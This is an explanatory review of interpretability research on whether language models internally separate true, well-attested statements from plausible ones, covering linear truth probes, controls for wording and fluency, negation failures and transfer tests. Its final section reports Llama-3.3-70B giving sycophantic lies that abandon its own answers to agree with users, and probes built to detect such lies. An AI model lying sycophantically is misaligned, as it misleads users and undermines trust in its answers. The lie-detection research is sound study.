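# Do language models internally distinguish well-attested facts from merely plausible-sounding ones?

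## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots built on such models give right and wrong answers in the same assured prose, so the wording does not show whether an answer rests on something many sources reported or merely sounds plausible. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have therefore looked for the difference in the model's internal numbers. A statement can be true, widely reported, believable, smoothly worded or about a famous person, and the results are easy to misread because papers often treat a measurement of one of these properties as evidence about another.

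### What training rewards

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the first training stage, called pretraining. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if the training text put New Orleans in Alabama, it would raise the probability of "Alabama".

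When thousands of pages repeat a fact, a model that predicts the text well also gets the fact right. This is not so for text with a regular form but arbitrary content, such as a birthday. Nothing else about a person determines their birthday, so a model that has not memorised it can get the format right but must guess the date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

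They also prove a lower bound on such errors. Take all plausible strings and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Use the model's own probabilities as a test of validity, counting a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Call the failure rate of this test, on an even mix of valid strings and random errors, err_iiv. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

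err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the model's probabilities sort right dates from wrong ones no better than a coin flip, err_iiv is one half and nearly every date the model generates is wrong. The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors at all. One consequence is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

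This theorem concerns output probabilities, so it doesn't settle whether a model internally distinguishes facts it has learned from plausible guesses. A model could have a clear internal signal that it has no date stored for a person and still spread its probability over 365 dates, because in the training text a date nearly always follows "was born on". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that predicting text and asserting facts have different aims, and gives the example of a typing aid, which should suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". Later training could teach a model to withhold an answer when such a signal is present. But Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them learns to guess.

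Philosophers disagree about how much follows from the training objective. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. On their account, beliefs succeed by being true, whereas the model's internal states succeed by helping to predict text, and a false but simpler picture might do that better. Hofweber and colleagues allow that later training on human ratings can add truthfulness as a second standard. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's goal does not determine its methods. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still track the truth in some domains because it helps. On either view, a pretrained model may separate fact from plausible text internally but need not, so only experiments can settle whether a given model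 does.

### Truth, attestation, plausibility, fluency and familiarity

A statement is true if the world is as it describes. It is well-attested if many independent and reliable sources in the training text assert it as fact. The sources must be independent because a thousand copies of one press release make a claim more frequent without corroborating it. A statement is plausible if it fits the general patterns of the world or of text, whether or not any source asserts it. Fluency is the probability the model assigns to the wording as text, which researchers can read directly from its output. Entity familiarity is whether a name appeared in the training text often enough for the model to recall facts about it. Those facts are part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is everything it can produce from its trained weights without help from the prompt.

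Four statements pull these properties apart.

| Statement | True | Well-attested as fact | Plausible | Fluent | Familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | Only in the story | Only as fiction | As text, not as a real event | Yes | Yes |
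| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates | Neither true nor false | No | Yes, in form | The frame, not the names | No |

Obama made his political career in Chicago, so the false statement about him is a sensible guess for someone who never learned the answer. The sentence about Frodo restates the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*, which is often retold on the web, but every retelling goes back to one novelist. Norminsk does not exist. It appears in one of 876 affirmative statements about invented cities in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to make such names. A program counts how often short letter sequences follow one another in real place names, then uses those counts to generate new names that look real but match no place on record.

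Fluency is the easiest of these properties to mistake for truth, because the two often go together. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability assigned to it by LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta. The correlation was 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and −0.63 for the negated versions, "The city of X is not in Y". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rated "France" the most likely country, even though that makes the sentence false.

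Truth and attestation are harder to separate. Their columns in the table agree in every row, and the two also coincide in most datasets in this field. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this happens because researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and among such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. To separate truth from attestation, an experiment needs popular misconceptions, which are false but widely asserted, or truths that hardly anyone has written down. Attestation is also hard to measure directly, since most developers do not publish their training text. Dies and colleagues had to infer what was in their models' training text from how they had built the statements, treating famous fiction as probably seen and generated names as probably unseen.

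### The tools

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the methods on which nearly all of the evidence depends. An activation is the vector, usually of thousands of numbers, that a model computes for a token at a given layer. The residual stream is the running sum of these vectors. Each layer computes a new vector from the current total and adds it back. What the model has computed about a sentence by its twentieth layer, for example, is therefore held in one vector per token.

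A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text using only the model's activations. A researcher gives the model statements labelled true or false and records an activation h for each one, for example at the final full stop. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. If w separates the true statements from the false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

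AUROC is the usual measure of how well a probe or other detector works. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People then interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The interpretation remains a guess until someone changes the feature and the model's output shifts accordingly.

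Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures what changes. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced individual activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing activations at the city name moved the verdict towards "TRUE", as expected. So did replacing those at the end of the statement and at its full stop, where information about the whole sentence seems to collect.

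In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to a model's activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that something along that direction influences the output. Barez and colleagues warn that adding one direction can change several features at once, and that a direction that works on one model or task may fail on another.

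### Three readings of a successful probe

Suppose a probe distinguishes true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy. The model may encode truth, or it may encode something that correlates with truth in the test statements. It may also encode neither, in which case the probe learned the distinction from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can score well by memorising labels. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using parts of speech rather than truth. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network reached 97.3%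 and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is little evidence of what ELMo represents. This is the main reason the field prefers linear probes.

Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels on its training data when each activation has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred statements (one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354). Testing on new statements helps, but it helps less if they reuse the same cities and countries. Hewitt and Liang's random tags were learnable because the test words had occurred in training.

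A correlate of truth is harder to rule out, because the probe is then detecting something real. A probe that detected only how probable the text was would do well on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and worse than chance on their negations. As another control, they used nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this text learns about probability but not truth, so it provides a baseline for the other probes. Marks and Tegmark also name "close association" as a possible correlate. Beijing and China, for example, are closely associated whatever a sentence claims about them. The two Obama statements are a fair test of this, since text links him closely to both cities. A strong link to the wrong city can itself produce a false answer, known as an associated hallucination.

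*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that leaked into training data, recommends also comparing a probe with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If word choice alone separates the statements, the activations may add nothing. The paper also repeats a point accepted in the probing literature, that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. A failed probe shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at that layer and token. The property may still be present elsewhere or in another form.

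Even if the model encodes truth, it may not use it, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. One check is to delete the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the model was relying on something along that direction. If they don't, the model may still be using a second copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues caution.

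### When an internal state would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy, which means that the answers a probe reads from the state should mostly be right on questions the model ought to get right, such as the locations of large cities. Open questions in economics or philosophy can't test accuracy because nobody can check the answers.

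Coherence means that the state respects logic and meaning. A high score for "Paris is in France" should come with a low score for its negation, and two sentences that mean the same thing should score alike. This can be checked without knowing the answers. For example, a high score for "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" should come with a low score for "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd", whichever is true. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 models for coherence with probes that give probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither", both for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". Exact coherence was uncommon, but the adjustment needed to reach it was small, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. Some of the coherence may come from the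 probes, since the labels for the conditionals already followed the logic being tested.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the model's internal state work across subjects. For example, a probe fitted on statements about cities should also work on statements about the sizes of numbers. Without uniformity, researchers could not rely on a probe for questions whose answers are unknown, where reading the model's beliefs would be most useful.

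The last condition is use, which means that the model has to rely on the state when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then suggests a newspaper for the rain instead of an umbrella. Real cases are rarely this simple. A deceptive model would need an accurate record of the truth as much as an honest one would, so the same internal state could lead to opposite answers, and a test for use has to assume something about the model's goal.

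## How a truth direction is found and why training might produce one

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes one of the first attempts to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell could find no suitable dataset of clearly true and clearly false statements on several unrelated subjects, so they built one. For most subjects, they took true statements from a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The dataset has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science.

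They ran each statement through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was labeled true or false. Each time, they trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth. Learning only which cities belong to which countries would not help the network on a test about animals.

Accuracy on the unseen subject averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two open models from Meta, where guessing gives 50%. With OPT's 20th layer, the best of the five tested, the network reached 81% on cities and companies but only 61% on animals and 62% on chemical elements. Asking OPT whether a statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, also gave 54%. Azaria and Mitchell also considered using the probability the model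 assigns to a sentence, but long sentences and rare words lower that probability whether or not the sentence is true.

### From pairs of statements to a direction

Marks and Tegmark replaced the neural network with linear probes and used simpler statements, and most later work follows their procedure. The first step is to write pairs of true and false statements. For cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, they wrote one sentence that named the correct country and one that named a wrong country. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

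They took the activation at the full stop, at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B, because their patching experiments had pointed to the end of the statement. They gave the model each statement alone, without asking the model to judge it. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this problem in six small models by leaving out the full stop. The average AUROC at the input layer was then 0.534, before the models had computed anything about the sentence. When the full stop is included, both sentences of a pair end in the same token, so the score there is exactly 0.5.

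The simplest way to get a direction from the activations is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the mean of the false ones. The probe subtracts the overall mean from each activation h, computes θ·h, and labels the statement true if the result is positive.

An activation in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 numbers, which Marks and Tegmark reduce to two for plotting. An invented example with only two numbers shows how the method works. In it, a true statement adds (2, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts (2, 0). The model also adds (1, 1) if the city is European and subtracts (1, 1) if it is South American.

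| Statement | Activation h | θ·h, with θ = (4, 0) | w·h, with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| Lima is in Peru | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| Lima is in France | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ is (4, 0), which points exactly along the direction that encodes truth. On data like these, logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, w = (1, −1). The gap is about 2.8 along w, compared with 2 along θ. w tilts away from the truth direction because this cancels the influence of the city's continent.

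Both probes label all four statements correctly, but steering with them has different effects. Adding θ to "Paris is in Peru" gives (3, 1), the activation of "Paris is in France". With the logistic probe's direction, raising the score of the average false statement to that of the average true one requires adding (2, −2). This moves "Paris is in Peru" to (1, −1), the activation of "Lima is in Peru", which changes the city as well as the truth value.

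Marks and Tegmark found the same contrast in LLaMA-2-13B. They fitted directions on city statements and their negations, then used them to steer the model's verdicts on translations such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The difference of means scored 0.85 for changing verdicts from false to true and 0.97 for true to false. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. For new statements from the same dataset as the training data, where tilting helps, they multiply θ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which makes a similar correction.

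The last step is to test the probe on a different subject. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model transferred less well. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent something more general than the features of any one dataset.

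### Ruling out probable text and wording

Control probes trained on nonfactual text provide part of the evidence for calling this direction "truth". These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its log probability have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability run in opposite directions, such as the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Truth probes often succeeded on those datasets, so they must be using more than the probability of the text.

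The steering results are less clear-cut. The difference-of-means direction from the nonfactual text still scored 0.70 when used to steer LLaMA-2-13B into calling false translations true. Marks and Tegmark tested steering only on the translations, where truth and probability are closely linked. They suspect this link is the cause, but they list the result as unexplained.

The wording of the statements may also reveal their labels. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a re-analysis from October 2026, Garg tested this by training ordinary classifiers, with no language model involved, on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each statement. Within most single datasets these classifiers scored close to chance (46% on the city statements), but on the two sets of number comparisons they reached 97% to 99%. For example, a statement that some number is larger than ninety-something is usually false,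 so a classifier can learn the answer from the words. A probe's high score within those two datasets is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because cues learned on one set of words seldom help on another. Garg compared the wording classifiers with Marks and Tegmark's published difference-of-means probes. The figures below are accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
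|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City statements only | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording is useless and the probes are nearly perfect, so they depend on something the model adds. In the last two rows, the probes did badly. "Seventy-one is larger than fifty-four" is true, and changing "larger" to "smaller" makes it false, so every wording cue from the first dataset gives the wrong answer in the second. The wording classifier got every answer wrong, and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly. This fits Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations, where "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite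 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Even in the larger model, the probe scored 0.55, barely above chance. On the negated cities, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

A likely explanation is that a probe trained on one kind of statement learns to detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as a close association between the terms. Paris and France are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France", which is false, as in "Paris is in France", which is true. When the training data contain both forms, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use something else. Negation also caused trouble for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and later work examined the problem in detail.

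Neither control separates truth from attestation. The negated translations come closest, because hardly any text contains a sentence like "'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", and the probes still classify such sentences correctly. But the underlying fact, that "nariz" means "nose", is in every Spanish dictionary, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their statements to distinguish what is true from what is "commonly believed".

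### Why predicting text could favour tracking truth

It is not obvious why training on next-token prediction should produce a truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a statement's truth affects what comes after it. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to then call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" may move on to the other planets.

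In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) state a related idea mathematically. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

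Their evidence from real text is modest. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). In this kind of annotation, however, a false event is usually one that the article presents as not having happened, as in "the bank did not collapse". The clustering of such events is therefore only indirect evidence that mistaken or dishonest claims cluster.

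To show that the tendency would be enough, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores whether the first pair was right can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be certain after a correct one and spread its probability evenly after an incorrect one. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

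H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit if half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The saving is small when falsehoods are rare, but it is never zero as long as there are some.

They then worked out how a transformer with a single attention layer could do the checking. After training, given the subject "France", the layer adds a vector for the expected attribute, "Paris", and subtracts a vector for France. Given an attribute, it subtracts a vector for that attribute and adds one for the subject it belongs to. For "France, Paris", these additions and subtractions cancel. For "France, Rome", they sum to Paris minus Rome plus Italy minus France. If these four vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the squared length of the sum is 4, compared with 0 for the correct pair.

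The network then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length. An activation with a large remainder is scaled down more, which shrinks everything else in it, including the evidence for the second attribute. The model therefore predicts "Tokyo" more confidently after a true pair than after a false one. Components that are the same in every text, such as the marker for a token's position, are also larger after a true pair, and a linear probe can detect this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from false at the first attribute in this model.

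Training went through two phases. In a one-layer model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches. At that stage the model predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. After around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, true and false texts quite suddenly became linearly separable, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because the check compares the text with a stored answer, which the model must learn first. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, but it still occurred at 0.999. When every training text was true, the model had not developed the separation by the end of training.

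Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases on sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, such as people's languages and birthplaces, each with a false alternative. Ravfogel and colleagues had grouped true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment tested the mechanism but not whether natural text has this pattern.

They ran two checks on models trained on natural text. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A general tendency to continue the prompt's pattern would have the same effect, so this result fits their explanation but isn't specific to it. They also added the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of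 the correct answer even after false sentences, so the direction influences what the model writes.

The other check used copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released versions saved at many points in training. The probe's task here was to classify the sentences in the prompt as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
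| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation rises faster, as expected from the small model, but the two phases overlap and there is no sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore come to track truth for the same reason as the small one, even if the mechanism is different.

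### Falsehoods in the company of truths

In the artificial language, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in training. Nothing in the mechanism compares a statement with the world. False attributes are random, so no single falsehood occurs often enough for the model to memorise it.

Real falsehoods do recur, and many appear among true statements. Suppose many schoolbooks say, in otherwise accurate chapters on China, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A model trained on them would learn to expect this claim about the Great Wall. When the claim came up again, it would match what the model had learned, so the model would treat it like any true statement. Marking it as false would not improve prediction, because the sentences that follow it are mostly true. The claim that the Earth is flat also appears in many texts, but usually beside other false claims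 or in order to be refuted, so marking it as false helps the model predict the surrounding text.

If this account is right, the direction tracks what is presented as true in the training text. For most facts, that means tracking how well attested they are, but a thousand copies of one mistaken source could have much the same effect as a thousand independent reports. This is an inference from the account, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not test it. The closest to a direct test are experiments that implant false claims in a model through further training.

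### Known facts and the single axis

The word "direction" suggests that a model's information about truth lies along one line. In July 2026, Vicidomini examined how far this holds in 14 small models of up to about three billion parameters. For each pair of one true and one false sentence, the method takes the difference between their activations, then finds the single axis that accounts for most of these differences. Vicidomini compares this axis with a logistic-regression probe, which can use every dimension of the activation.

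In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and the full probe had 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure, the figures fell to 0.792 and 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact sentences. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal lies mostly on one axis when the model knows a fact and is more spread out when it does not.

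The comparison across models partly supports this. The last column below shows the share of the full probe's AUROC above 0.5 that the axis recovers, calculated from Vicidomini's CounterFact figures.

| Model | Facts known | Axis | Full probe | Gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 82% |
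| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 | 71% |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 | 53% |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 | 98% |

Vicidomini states that within each model family the gap shrinks as factual knowledge increases. The Llama models fit this, but the smallest Qwen model, the Granite models and the Gemma models do not. The trend holds better for the share of the signal recovered, where only the Gemma models are an exception. Differences between families are larger than the trend. Llama-3.2-1B has more factual knowledge than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its axis recovers much less of the signal.

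A gap between logistic regression and the difference of means also does not necessarily mean that truth is spread over several dimensions. In the example with Paris and Lima, truth lay on exactly one line, but logistic regression still found a wider separation because it could cancel out the effect of the city's continent. Weaker knowledge might leave a fainter signal that other features obscure more easily.

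Mixing different kinds of statement had a much larger effect than obscurity. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, the axis's score in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638, while the full probe's score stayed at 0.841. Vicidomini attributes most of this gap to the truth direction varying between kinds of statement.

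## Where truth directions stop working

Negation gave the first clear sign that a truth direction can depend on the kind of statement. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's design on negated versions of its training statements. It failed, although judging "Paris is not in France" takes no more knowledge than judging "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failure to the probing methods of the time.

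Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation the same year, in *Truth is Universal*. On their account, two directions carry truth. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, t_P, true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the opposite side if they are negated. A true affirmative statement therefore adds t_G + t_P to the activation and a false one subtracts it. For negated statements the vector is t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, so how well it separates negated statements depends on

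(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe also works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, but labels them backwards if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

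The lengths of the two directions change along with this. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage in how the model processes a sentence.

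Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negations also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models rather than the probes. But they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally long, and a later layer might have done better.

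Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained new classifiers on negated statements, found that these did as well as classifiers for the original statements, and blamed the old probes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier trained only on negated statements can learn to label a statement false when its terms are closely associated, as Paris and France are. The mid-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues are more convincing because they were never trained on negated statements. Failures on negation are therefore mainly evidence against probes trained on one sentence form or taken from too early a layer. In capable models, they aren't evidence against a truth signal, but they do rule out the idea that a model encodes truth the same way at every layer.

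### Truths that take calculation

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to tell whether a statement is true. Probes trained on single city facts transferred to conjunctions of two facts but not to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, so the activations contain some information about the answer, but not along the direction that works for single facts. The single-fact probes' performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, because with only two the model can check both without counting.

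Arithmetic gave a similar result. At layer 25, true and false equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated well, but they overlapped more as the number of operations rose to two and then three. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse whether the model could answer the harder questions, so the separation may have weakened because the model did not know the answers.

One of their results is evidence for a general signal. A probe trained only on one-step arithmetic classified statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Any particular sum probably appears in few texts, so this probe can hardly depend on how often texts assert a statement. The direction it found seems to cover both answers the model works out and facts it recalls.

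### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The most systematic test of how far truth probes transfer comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled statements of five types, giving these examples:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
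- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

For the ethical type, they filtered an existing dataset down to 4,000 short examples. For each of the other types, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements, half of them false. They ran the main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, placing each statement in the assistant's reply and averaging its layer 33 activations over all tokens.

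Two further datasets involve lying. One covers sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, which they counted as lies. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, where the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

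The examples of expectation-inverted lying were Azaria and Mitchell's statements, placed after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". True statements were labelled as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the probes trained on truth types scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets.

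Some of the false statements were made by adding "not", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", so their wording might have distinguished them from the true ones. But wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the ethical examples the assistant replies either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either reply can be correct.

A more likely reason for the good transfer is that in all five types the user asks for a fact or a moral verdict, so a true statement is also the reply that fits the request. A probe could learn either property, or a mixture. In the inverted dataset, the fitting reply is false, so a probe that detected only literal truth would get nearly every label backwards, for an AUROC near 0, while one that detected only whether the reply fits the request would score near 1. The actual score of 0.55 suggests a mixture. A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored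 about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed. Some information about literal truth therefore seems to remain when the model plays a dishonest person.

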